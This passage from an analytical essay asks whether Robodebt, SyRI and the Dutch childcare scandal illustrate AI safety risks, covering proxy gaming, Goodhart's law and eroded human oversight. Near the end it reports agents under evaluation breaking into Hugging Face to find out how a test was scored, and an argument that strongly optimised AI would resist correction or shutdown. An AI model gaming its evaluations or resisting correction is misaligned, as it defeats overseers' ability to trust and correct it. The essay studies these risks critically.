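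Lazarus draws a lesson for future AI without making any of these mistakes. Lazarus states that Robodebt was not an AI system but still calls it a cautionary tale, because it shows the need to design systems for a complex and uncertain world. This claim is more modest than Crikey's, and the mismatch between averaging and recipients' uneven pay supports it.

### Other uses, and texts that choose other examples

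*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on what it means for people to control AI, comes closest to treating one of the cases as a small version of the larger danger. It gives the childcare scandal as an example of AI systems that "arguably had misaligned goals", and adds that such misalignment in a component can turn into bad decisions by the whole organisation that uses it. This idea is useful because it covers both the model and the officials around it. But the paper describes the discriminatory model as "leading to" the scandal, which gives the model too much of the blame. Bad goals are also easier to find in the repayment rule than in a model that only ranked applications for review.

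*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses Robodebt to argue for a register of AI agents, so that anyone can later establish who was responsible for what an agent did, and under what authority. It cites research that blames Robodebt on the lack of an auditable layer between the policy and its operation, such as a register of sources or published criteria for reviewing a decision. It then claims that an unregistered agent puts everyone it affects "in the same position" as people caught in a legal grey area of this kind. But people with robodebts knew which department was demanding money, and Deanna Amato was able to take the Commonwealth to court, whereas someone harmed by an anonymous AI agent might not know whom to sue. The proposal may well be sensible, but a register would not have given Amato any new information.

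The AI safety organisation that uses the cases most directly is Good Ancestors, an Australian charity whose aims include reducing existential risk. It made a submission to a federal consultation on automated decisions, which ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In its summary, *Automated Decision-Making*, the charity argues that officials will need better tools to oversee AI as it becomes more powerful, comparing them to engineers who check machined parts with precision instruments instead of the naked eye. It also argues that an Australian AI Safety Institute would help the government implement the Robodebt commission's Recommendation 17.2, which concerned a body to monitor and audit automated decision-making.

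The royal commission recommended that someone check automated systems like Robodebt. Australia has since set up an institute that is loosely connected to that recommendation. Its work includes AI alignment and the risks of AI agents interacting with each other, according to ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making. This expertise could help an auditor examine a machine-learning model, but it isn't needed to find an error like Robodebt's, which was to estimate fortnightly income by dividing a year's pay by 26.

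The charity's earlier submission is interesting for leaving Robodebt out. Good Ancestors Policy's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) dates from October 2023, three months after the Royal Commission's report, and runs to 24 pages without mentioning any of the three cases. Its examples include:

- a drug-discovery system that designed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours
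- apps that make fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs
- a chatbot that reportedly persuaded a user to end his life
- ChaosGPT, an autonomous agent that an anonymous user told to destroy humanity, with no success.

To illustrate a government service contributing to a death, the charity Good Ancestors Policy imagined a state agency with a dangerous chatbot. It did not use Robodebt, a real scheme with documented deaths that had been in the news all year. The omission fits the charity's argument. New South Wales judged the risk of AI by how agencies used it, and the charity wanted a second measure for dangers that come from the system itself. Robodebt was dangerous almost entirely because of how a government used it, so it would have supported the state's existing approach.

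The submission contains a practical version of the common-cause argument. It suggests that a process for protecting residents from harmful apps could become a model for dealing with larger risks, and that delay in addressing present dangers would leave the state more exposed to later ones. The benefit comes from practice in regulating, so the argument doesn't require the two kinds of harm to have the same cause.

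Elsewhere, AI safety writers use other examples even where a welfare case would fit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that people could lose control of AI through many small decisions, "each justified by time saved or costs reduced". That could describe a department giving up file reviews, but the paper's comparison is with power grids, which people depend on too much to switch off. The textbook *AI Safety Book* illustrates bad proxies with Hanoi, where the authorities paid for rat tails and people cut off the tails without reducing the number of rats. A web search found no posts about Robodebt on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, though it could easily have missed comments and passing mentions.

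AI safety advocates cite SyRI even less often than Robodebt. Neither Brauner and Chan nor Crikey mentions it, which is a little surprising, because the Hague ruling was precautionary and safety advocates want governments to take precautions.

### What a small case can do for a large claim

A small case can support a claim about a much larger danger in three ways. It can prove that a mechanism exists, which takes only one good example. It can make an abstract danger vivid, which helps people understand it but adds no evidence. It can also give evidence that the larger danger is more likely, which is the hardest of the three.

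A case raises the probability of a catastrophe only if the case was more likely to happen in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent. They think that a scandal like Robodebt had a 90 per cent chance of happening if the catastrophe is coming and an 80 per cent chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies their starting odds by the ratio of these two chances:

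(5 / 95) × (90 / 80) = 0.059, or a probability of about 5.6 per cent

If the scandal was equally likely either way, the probability stays at 5 per cent. Governments mistreated people on benefits long before they used software, so the two chances should be close, and Robodebt should hardly change anyone's estimate.

| Text | Case | What it uses the case for | How well the case fits |
|---|---|---|---|
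| Brauner and Chan | Childcare benefits | Vividness; the mechanism of handing decisions to AI for efficiency | Well for scale, partly for the mechanism |
| Crikey | Robodebt | Vividness; the mechanism of misaligned AI | Well for vividness, poorly for the mechanism |
| *Reframing AI Loss of Control* | Childcare benefits | The mechanism of a flawed component causing bad decisions | Partly, since the repayment rule did most of the financial damage |
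| *Law at the Speed of AI* | Robodebt | The mechanism of decisions that nobody can trace or audit | Partly, since people knew who had billed them |
| Good Ancestors | Robodebt | None of the three; it cites the commission's authority for a new institute | Loosely |

None of these texts claims outright that a welfare case makes catastrophe more likely. Brauner and Chan base that part of their argument on AI's growing abilities and on economic pressure. Crikey comes closest, saying that Robodebt's lessons are "far-reaching into the future".

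Robodebt is better evidence for the narrower claim that officials may ignore warnings about a harmful system. Crikey blames those who "knew and did not act", but doesn't apply the point to more capable AI. Doing so would have helped its case more than discussing misaligned software did.

### Borrowing the victims' experience

A critic could accept all of this and still object to using these people's suffering to argue for a different cause. Crikey names a 22-year-old man who took his own life after receiving a debt notice, and two paragraphs later asks governments to invest in AI alignment. People with robodebts wanted refunds, an apology and consequences for those responsible. Using their cases to argue for alignment makes them evidence in an argument they never joined, and can shift blame from ministers to machines.

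Snoswell (2023) makes a related criticism in *What is ‘AI alignment’?*, written within a week of the commission's report. He calls alignment itself a speculative way of looking at safety that misses the real harms of current systems and the practical ways to deal with them. On this view, Crikey recommended the wrong remedy for one of those harms.

The objection applies to both sides. Campaigners also cited the Dutch parents to argue about what a summit on advanced AI should discuss, which was not the parents' dispute either. Learning from one disaster to prevent another is not wrong in principle. Australians for AI Safety (2024), a campaign whose spokesperson runs Good Ancestors, complains that lessons too often come only after something has gone wrong, which it says would be too late with very capable AI. Someone who believes this has good reason to study smaller failures.

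It seems fairer to ask whether the account is accurate and whether the proposed remedy would have helped the people it describes. Brauner and Chan do reasonably well. They simplify the Dutch case, but they also point out that the people most affected by welfare systems have had little say in how they are automated, and they ask for outside audits and human oversight, which could have helped the parents. Crikey calls for regulation and human oversight, which could also have helped. It also calls for investment in alignment, but no advance in that research would have changed a rule that officials had chosen and programmers had correctly implemented.

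## Was Robodebt a case of proxy gaming?

Averaged income was a bad proxy for what people earned each fortnight, and this could be used to defend Crikey's description of Robodebt as "misaligned". But a department can use a bad proxy for years without anybody gaming it. AI safety researchers usually have the narrower problem of proxy gaming in mind, in which a system raises its measured score in ways that do nothing for the goal behind the score, or that damage it.

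### A formal definition

A process may choose among possible actions by how much they raise P, a measured proxy for the true goal U. Gaming occurs when further selection keeps raising P while U stalls or falls. The process might be a person trying out ideas, a computer training a model, or an office that opens only the files with the highest scores.

The word "further" matters because a measure can be wrong without getting worse. A kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too heavy is equally wrong about the first bag of flour and the thousandth. But if a shop charges by the reading and its staff learn to rest a thumb on the pan, the readings go up and the customers get no more flour.

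*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, presents a mathematical model of how this happens. A person cares about several features of the world, and a robot (the paper's word for any AI system) receives a proxy that covers only some of them. More of each feature is better, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. Each feature also has a lowest possible value. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its proxy, and has no reason to use resources on anything the proxy leaves out.

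Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), so U = A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention, which the model represents as A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. The designer leaves C and D out of the proxy because they are harder to measure. Suppose that P = A + B, that no feature can fall below zero, and that the site starts with 2 each of A and B and 6 each of C and D:

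| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | P | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best point for the designer | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest possible proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As P rises from 10 to 14.1, U falls by almost six points and ends up below where it began. A designer who checked the results early on, before this decline, would conclude that the proxy worked.

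Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles at some final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest value. They also prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large under two conditions. The first, compactness, means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one missing feature can fall low enough.

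The philosopher Sven Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. His paper *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, happiness and beauty, and a proxy that measures only happiness. If there are 3 units of each to start with, maximising happiness lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25. If there are 2 of each, it raises the total from 4 to the same 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, but in the second, maximising even this crude proxy is better than doing nothing, because beauty can't fall below zero. Compactness also excludes any scale of value with a lower limit, although a proxy can fail on such a scale too.

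Neth's replacement, "Actual Balance", requires that some feature missing from the proxy starts above its minimum, and that every achievable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy is then certain to leave things worse than before. This only requires ranking states from better to worse, without putting exact numbers on them. But like the original theorems, it describes the end of the process and not how soon the decline begins.

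These results are versions of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which people usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways it can happen:

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors.
- **Extremal:** at extreme scores, the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds.
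- **Causal:** an action changes the proxy without changing the goal, or breaks the link between them.
- **Adversarial:** other people, with aims of their own, act on the measure.

The regressional kind is mild by itself. If the goal and the errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal spread, a case that scores 10 points above average on P will typically be 5 points above average on U. Selecting on P therefore still raises U, though by less than it raises P, and U falls only if something else goes wrong.

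### The averaging rule searched for nothing

Robodebt's software averaged a person's pay with a single division. It didn't compare different ways of spreading the pay to find the one that gave the biggest debt. The result for each file would have been the same however many other files the department processed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't apply to averaging, because the robot in their model changes the world to raise its score, while averaging had no score to raise and changed nobody's income.

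The rule did select, since a file became a debt only if the calculated overpayment was above zero. Manheim and Garrabrant treat a cut-off like this as enough to produce regressional errors. Glenn (2017), then Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, notes in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* that averaging favoured some people and overstated the debts of others. Overstated calculations are more likely to clear the cut-off, so the debts raised contain more overstatement on average than the files as a whole. This bias is real, but it doesn't grow as the department works through more files, because the cut-off stays the same.

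The number of files did grow. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in the 2016–17 financial year, about 39 times the earlier 20,000 a year. People often say that it went from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 a week, which over a full year would be a 52-fold increase. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues give both numbers in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by the Ombudsman's own project team, and a Senate committee reported the same weekly rate for November 2016 to March 2017 in Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*. But the weekly number counts letters, and a letter only opened a review.

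A tolerable fault can become a national scandal without any proxy gaming, just because more files are reviewed. If one review in ten produced a false debt, 20,000 reviews would produce 2,000 false debts and 783,000 would produce 78,300. The harm would be about 39 times as large at the same error rate.

In practice the error rate probably did rise, for two reasons that also have nothing to do with search. First, the department changed the rule before it had the software. From July 2015, while programmers were still building the online system, compliance officers began doing by hand what it would later do automatically. They stopped asking employers for pay records, and averaged the tax office figure if the recipient didn't reply or gave an incomplete answer. They reviewed 100,000 files this way. The extra errors began with officers following a new instruction, and automation spread them.

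The second reason is that the department was working its way down the list. Glenn notes that those 100,000 files generally carried a higher risk of a real debt than later ones, so the full rollout may have included more people who owed nothing. If the share of real debts fell because the higher-risk files had been checked first, that would not be gaming.

Nobody can say how high the error rate was. The public argument at the time was about a figure of 20 per cent, the share of people who received a first letter, explained the mismatch and turned out to have no debt. Glenn objected to calling this an error rate. He thought it reasonable to ask people about a mismatch, and the share had been similar under the old process, at 17 per cent in 2007–08 and 25.5 per cent in 2009–10. He was right that the figure doesn't measure errors, but that is not reassuring, because the figure leaves out everyone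 who never replied, or who confirmed the annual total and received a false debt as a result. When he asked, the department told him it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high.

In Glenn's case studies, the system billed five people a total of A$16,211, which officers reduced to A$1,210 on review. Two of the five owed nothing and three owed something. All five had complained to the Ombudsman, so they are not a fair sample for estimating an error rate. The court's figure of 433,000 wrongful debts can't serve as an error rate either, because it counts everyone against whom the government asserted a debt unlawfully. Some of those people had been overpaid, but by less than the government claimed.

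Glenn suggested that the department test a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had not responded. In the model's terms, the department had been counting P, and he was asking it to measure U.

### Choosing the largest gaps

Gaming could have entered Robodebt through the choice of files. In an invented example, a department holds 1,000 files and calculates the overpayment that averaging would suggest for each one (the "gap"). In 100 files, people under-declared their income, and the gap is A$2,000 each. In another 300, people reported honestly but had irregular earnings, and averaging produces a false gap of A$6,800 each, about the same as the false debt in the worked example of the A$26,000 earner. The other 600 files have no gap.

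The department can review only 300 files. It can choose them at random from the 400 with a gap, or it can take the largest gaps first:

| Files reviewed | Real debts | False debts | Total billed (P) | Genuine overpayments found (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 with a gap | 100 | 300 | A$2,240,000 | A$200,000 |
| 300 of them, at random (on average) | 75 | 225 | A$1,680,000 | A$150,000 |
| The 300 largest gaps | 0 | 300 | A$2,040,000 | 0 |

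Choosing by size increases the total billed by A$360,000 but finds no genuine overpayments, and the share of false debts rises from 75 to 100 per cent. This meets the definition of gaming, although the averaging rule is the same in every row. The calculation also gives a high estimate of U, because it subtracts nothing for the people who receive false bills.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this mistake an "ignored additional cause". Both under-declaring and irregular work cause gaps, but the department cares only about under-declaring. If irregular work added only small random errors, the largest gaps would still mostly come from under-declaring. Here irregular work produces bigger gaps than under-declaring does, so it fills the top of the list, and the failure is extremal. If the people who under-declared had gaps of A$9,000, the same policy would work, because the first 100 files would all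 be real debts.

So it matters how the department chose files, and most of the record is evidence against this kind of gaming. Before Robodebt, data-matching turned up about 300,000 mismatches a year. The department used what Glenn calls a risk matrix to pick the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk, about one in 15, and investigated those. A larger gap may well have counted as a higher risk, though Glenn says only that the matrix identified the highest risk of non-compliance. But an officer then looked for the person's real fortnightly earnings. The department's guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried "every possible means" of finding them. Someone with a large false gap would usually have had to answer questions and find payslips, without ending up with a false debt.

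Robodebt dropped both the selection and the check. In early 2015 the department proposed to review every mismatch since 2010–11, which left much less room for picking the largest. The failure in the invented example requires both selection by size and averaging. The old process may have selected by size but rarely used averaging, while the full rollout used averaging but, by design, left little room for selection by size.

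The two may have overlapped in 2015–16, when officers averaged incomes in the 100,000 higher-risk files. If "higher risk" partly meant a larger gap, that batch could have contained an unusually high share of irregular earners. The department's pilot earlier in 2015 could not have detected this problem, because it also spread annual earnings evenly to calculate debts and counted a false debt as a success. About 70 per cent of its reviews resulted in a debt, rising to 77 per cent in the risk categories it had targeted, but the higher rate does not show that targeting found more genuine debts.

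Some case selection also continued later. The Robodebt Royal Commission's exhibits include a "Case Selection Strategy" for the renamed online system and a document titled "Case Selection Filters (PAYG)", after the pay-as-you-go tax data that employers report. A filter can do the opposite of gaming, for example by removing people whose circumstances are too complicated for the software. According to Glenn, the department sent more complicated cases to officers from February 2017.

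The Ombudsman's account of selection calls for some caution because it relies heavily on what the department told him. Clarke and colleagues quote the Royal Commission's finding that the circumstances created a reasonable perception that the Ombudsman's office had let the department influence the report. The evidence for the plan to review everything doesn't depend on his word, however, because the Royal Commission also recorded the 866,857 mismatches in the first proposal. Selection by size may explain some false debts in the early batch, but it is a poor explanation for the scheme as a whole.

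### Budget savings as the proxy

The savings figure that officials gave ministers is a better candidate for gaming. Suppose the true goal was to recover what people really owed, at a reasonable cost, and the proxy was the saving forecast for a proposal in the budget. Officials, unlike the averaging rule, could compare designs and choose the one with the larger forecast. Adding years of old records raised the figure. So did making recipients find the evidence, since their time cost the department nothing, and averaging their income when they failed to find it. Meers and colleagues call the decision to average "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system", because officers no longer had to obtain pay records. A false debt also looks like a saving until somebody successfully disputes it. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as adversarial, specifically a cobra effect, in which an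 incentive leads people to raise the measure in a way that the person offering it didn't intend. The name comes from a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. InnovationAus says more generally that the budget process encourages opportunistic proposals that overpromise. The result also fits, since ministers expected A$1.7 billion and the scheme lost money. But the evidence doesn't show that officials compared several designs and chose averaging because it gave the highest figure. They may have had only one design and a strong wish to see it approved. This reading is plausible on the present evidence, and it fits the definition much better than anything the software did.

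### Does SyRI fit any better?

SyRI did rank people in a loose sense, since it selected those whose records matched enough risk indicators. Some people would match by coincidence, so regressional errors were likely. But gaming would mean that stricter selection found no more fraud, or less, and nobody has published the results needed to check. The software also didn't search for new indicators, if the state is right that officials fixed them in advance.

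The Dutch state defended its secrecy about SyRI in court by arguing that claimants would game the indicators if they knew them. This worry is plausible and falls under Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category, but the secrecy also kept outsiders from checking whether the indicators measured fraud.

The tax authority's childcare model is closer to a system that searches, because training is a search for the settings that best reproduce past decisions. Its proxy was the set of old applications that officials had marked as incorrect, so the model would score better if it copied any prejudice in those marks. But the search produced a ranking of applications for manual review, and the model could not look for new ways to make an application appear incorrect.

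### Systems that do search

Modern AI systems are different because developers train them by searching. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out behaviour and adjusts itself towards whatever earns a higher reward, which is nearly always a proxy. Neth cites experiments in which Gao and colleagues trained systems against a simplified model of the reward. As in the website example, the true result rose at first and then fell as training went on.

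Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, build a case for limiting such training:

1. A trained model never fully achieves the objective its developers set, because data, computing power and the model's own capacity are all finite.
2. The objective is itself only a proxy for what the developers want.
3. Under strong optimisation, these gaps can grow until a higher score means a worse result.
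4. Nobody can locate the point where this begins in advance.
5. A very capable system in this condition would tend to resist correction, since people who can switch it off or restrict it stand in the way of a higher score.
6. Developers should therefore accept a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI.

Robodebt illustrates only the second step. It used averaged income in place of fortnightly income, and the difference mattered enormously. The software had no training to continue, so Robodebt has no bearing on the third step, which is what makes the argument frightening. The third step is also the least certain. Maier and colleagues think the severe form of failure is plausibly the default, but Neth's point about timing applies here too. A proof that things eventually go wrong doesn't show whether they will do so within the range of systems anyone will build.

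Recent incidents are more relevant evidence of proxy gaming than any welfare case. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. It reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. They were looking for a way to score well that the test had not offered them.

This still isn't a complete case of proxy gaming, which would also require the agents to score higher without doing the intended task better. But the agents were searching, which Robodebt's averaging rule did not do. The rule would have made the same mistake on every file, and anyone with a calculator and a few payslips could have found it. An agent that searches can produce new kinds of error, so checking its past results offers less protection. Incidents like this one, and not Robodebt, are therefore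 suitable small examples of the danger from advanced AI.

### What the proxy reading leaves out

Describing Robodebt as a measurement problem misses a legal fault that remained even when the income average was accurate. Suppose a recipient earned the same amount every fortnight and declared too little. The average would have been correct, but the department would still have had no lawful basis for a debt if the average was its only evidence, because the law required it to establish what the person had actually earned. Proxy gaming, in which a proxy diverges from its target, cannot explain why this debt would be unlawful, since the average matches the person's earnings.

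Robodebt also differs from typical proxy gaming because officials were advised of the legal problem before the scheme began. Engineers usually learn that a reward was badly written only when they discover that a model has exploited it. LSJ reports that the Department of Social Services raised the need for new legislation throughout January and February 2015, months before the scheme started, and that the proposal that reached Cabinet did not disclose the intended use of averaging.

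The formal model also assumes that one person's goals define success. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot serves a single human, who ends up with less than they wanted. In Robodebt, the government set the goals, but its mistakes harmed welfare recipients. Neth compares features of the world to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where the features missing from a proxy are the parties with no representative. Recipients' time and peace of mind were unrepresented in this sense, because the savings estimate left them out.

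But a party can be missing because the others forgot about it or because they chose to exclude it, and the mathematics is the same in both cases. If Graycar and Masters are right that the process was meant to stigmatise people on benefits, or if a minister mainly wanted to look tough on welfare, then the frightening letters served that purpose and the proxy did not fail. Neth's most practical remedy is to stop optimising once things are visibly getting worse, but Neth adds that institutions may have their own reasons to continue. Robodebt's managers continued for almost three years after the complaints reached the newspapers.

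## Was human oversight worn away, or removed on purpose?

The cases also bear on a different safety worry, the loss of human oversight, which is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what an automated system does. The worry is that organisations hand over decisions a little at a time, because each handover saves work, until nobody can take the decisions back. Robodebt looks like an early stage of this, since officers once opened every file and later opened hardly any.

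Oversight can fail in at least three ways: the overseer may be unable to understand the system, may defer to it by accepting its results without using the power to question them, or may know what is wrong and let the system continue. People who fear advanced AI mostly worry about the first two, so it matters which failure occurred in Robodebt and SyRI.

### What became of the checks on Robodebt

The Department of Human Services deliberately took its officers out of the process. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the predicted savings depended on running nearly everything online and keeping staff out of it if possible. The letters' designers, who had taken advice on "behavioural insights", left out the compliance division's phone number so that recipients would have to use the website. Officers had instructions to send people back there. The website then worked so badly that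 the department hired large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, but it continued to average people's incomes.

The department had evidence of what it was giving up by moving away from manual calculation. In 2014, before the scheme began, it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95 per cent of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The summary doesn't give the size of the differences or the number that went against the recipient, but the averaging method still failed the test.

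Legal advice was another check. A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for social security law, and its in-house lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The Attorney-General's Department summarises what happened next:

- On 16 January 2015 an official in Social Services strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, against the proposal. She later agreed that the legal advice he described was unequivocal.
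- Social Services sent Human Services its objections. Mark Withnell of Human Services passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD".
- On 23 January Human Services sent back a draft from which Withnell had removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning", along with any mention of new legislation.
- Social Services got the legislation back into the final brief, which Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services, signed on 20 February. The brief still didn't make it obvious that averaging was the reason a new law was needed.
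- By 3 March the draft for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. The version that went to a Cabinet committee on 25 March claimed that the way the department assessed income would not change.

The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had set out to mislead Cabinet. It could not conclude the same about two more junior officials, Jayson Ryman and Scott Britton, who had helped with the wording. A section of the Social Security Act permits averaging in a few specific circumstances, and in 2014 they had read it as general permission. They misunderstood the Act, but the software did what they expected. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports that the commission had also referred Morrison for investigation, in a sealed chapter since released, for knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not find that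 he had acted corruptly.

Staff lower down objected too. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). The public administration scholar Don Moynihan writes in *Robodebt: When automation fails* that compliance officers reported problems in person and in writing in early 2016, and that some staff told the national media that the department was imposing debts without proof. The agency's leaders dismissed the criticism.

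Claimants could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, if they could work out what the department had done. Some tribunal members set debts aside because an average alone could not prove what anyone had earned. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* explains that the department, which disagreed with these rulings, should have referred them to Social Services to consider an appeal to the tribunal's higher level. Instead, the department corrected the individual debt as directed and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal's first-level decisions went unpublished, which made them easier to ignore.

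One ruling did reach Social Services in mid-2018. The tribunal member had relied on an article by Terry Carney, a former member of the tribunal. Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice, and in August it received a draft stating that the law did not permit the department to work out entitlements by averaging tax office figures. Nobody had the draft finalised, and nobody acted on it.

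The Ombudsman came close to the same answer a year earlier. Social Services first gave his office a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, who thought averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the figures. The proposal had always included this. The Ombudsman then left the question of legal authority out of his April 2017 report. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public servant* quotes the Royal Commission's view that the report gave Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy". Ministers cited the report against journalists, academics and a Senate committee. When the Ombudsman's office raised the legal problem again in 2018, Human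 Services persuaded it not to mention the subject in its next report.

The courts were the only remaining check. In early 2019 a former student, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt, and in March the government's own lawyers advised that averaging could not establish it. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case, instead of defending averaging and letting a judge rule. The Solicitor-General's advice in September and Amato's case in November ended the practice, about five years after the first legal warning.

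Nearly all the key officials had the information they needed, so Robodebt is mostly a case of people who understood the problem and let the system continue. Those people also caused some of the exceptions. Cabinet ministers outside the two portfolios could not see the problem because the proposal hid it. The Ombudsman deferred to another department's lawyers, not to a computer.

### The Dutch checks

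Before parliament approved the legislation for SyRI, the Dutch Data Protection Authority objected to the plans, and advisers at the Council of State remarked that it was hard to think of any personal data the rules would not cover. These reviewers understood the danger, but they could only advise. The government made some changes but kept the long list of data, and parliament approved the legislation with little debate.

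Once SyRI was running, the labour inspectorate's analysts and the local investigators provided a check, because a risk report had no consequences until a person followed it up. Robodebt offered less to people who never answered its letters. A SyRI investigator could find out that a particular suspicion was wrong, but learning whether the indicators picked out the wrong people in general would have required comparing the people flagged with residents who were not. The Hague court also criticised the state for not carrying out a data-protection impact assessment for each SyRI project.

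The main failure in SyRI was therefore that outsiders, at least, could not understand the model, because the state kept it secret. By the state's own account, the model was a set of fixed indicators, which a judge could have read in an afternoon. Research on making complicated AI systems interpretable would not have helped, because the state already had an explanation and withheld it.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials who reviewed a high-scoring application could check the paperwork, but they could not tell whether the model's score came from a suspicious document or partly from the applicant's nationality. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to safety researchers' fear that a person will approve or reject a trained model's results without seeing how it produced them.

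In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, concluded in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards parents whose allowances it had stopped during one of its investigations into childminding agencies, and that it should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and members of parliament learned of it only in 2020. In August 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman also recommended compensation for these parents. Meanwhile, judges were upholding the all-or-nothing repayment rule in cases where the file clearly showed its effects. In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), blamed the government, parliament and the courts.

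| Check | What became of it | Main kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt: officers asking employers for pay records | Human Services removed it to save money | Understood and continued |
| Robodebt: legal advice, 2014 to 2018 | Officials hid it, contradicted it or left it in draft | Understood and continued |
| Robodebt: Cabinet | Received a proposal that concealed averaging | Could not understand |
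| Robodebt: tribunal | The department obeyed each ruling for one person only | Understood and continued |
| Robodebt: Ombudsman | Accepted the departments' account | Deferred, to officials |
| SyRI: advisers on privacy and legislation | The government largely overrode them | Understood and continued |
| SyRI: investigators | Could check a person, but probably not the model | Could not understand |
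| Childcare: officials reviewing applications | Received a score without reasons | Could not understand, possibly deferred |
| Childcare: lawyers, Ombudsman and judges | Managers ignored warnings; judges upheld the rule | Understood and continued |

The right-hand column involves some judgement. An administrative judge who accepts the tax authority's reading of a law is also deferring, so someone could reasonably classify the last row as deference, though to an institution.

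### Do officials defer to algorithms?

That leaves the officials who reviewed childcare applications. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite evidence against it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people trust computers more than experts, participants should have followed the algorithm more often.

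In the first experiment, with 605 participants, they did not. The second, with 904, had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert, so the prejudice was not specific to algorithmic advice.

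The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. The researchers ran it shortly after the childcare scandal became a national issue, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations, such as a difference between civil servants and the general public.

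Interviews support the same conclusion. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow asked front-line officials how they used algorithmic decision tools. They most often combined the tools with their own judgement, less often ignored them, and rarely deferred to them, though they may have overstated their independence to the researcher.

These results are reassuring only about officials who have evidence to weigh against the computer's advice. The experimenters gave every participant contrary evidence, whereas a Dutch official saw a high score with no reasons, and may also have had a heavy caseload and managers who wanted fraud found. Automation bias explains little of Robodebt, because the department had arranged for most debts to go out without an officer's decision.

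### The contrast with advanced AI, and the safety reply

Much safety research is about overseers who can't understand a system or can't stop it. Robodebt's overseers could understand the system, since anyone with a calculator could reproduce a debt, and they could also stop it. On 19 November 2019 a minister announced that the government would stop raising debts solely from averages, and the software did not prevent the change.

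Oversight was also lost fairly quickly. The crucial steps took a few months in early 2015, and officers stopped asking employers for records that July, before the online system existed. The defence of the scheme built up more slowly. The 2017 legal opinion helped to produce the Ombudsman's report, ministers used the report to answer critics, and each assurance made it more embarrassing to admit the mistake. By 2019 officials were protecting several years of public statements as well as a budget measure. The institutions had gradually made it harder for themselves to change course, though the obstacles were political.

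Safety advocates can reasonably reply that if officials ignored clear warnings about a simple system they could have switched off at any time, a better understanding of AI will not be enough to make its developers act. The companies that run advanced AI have revenue to protect, managers who prefer good news, lawyers who work for them and outside evaluators who depend on them for information. Robodebt's managers faced all of these pressures in some form, with budget savings in place of revenue.

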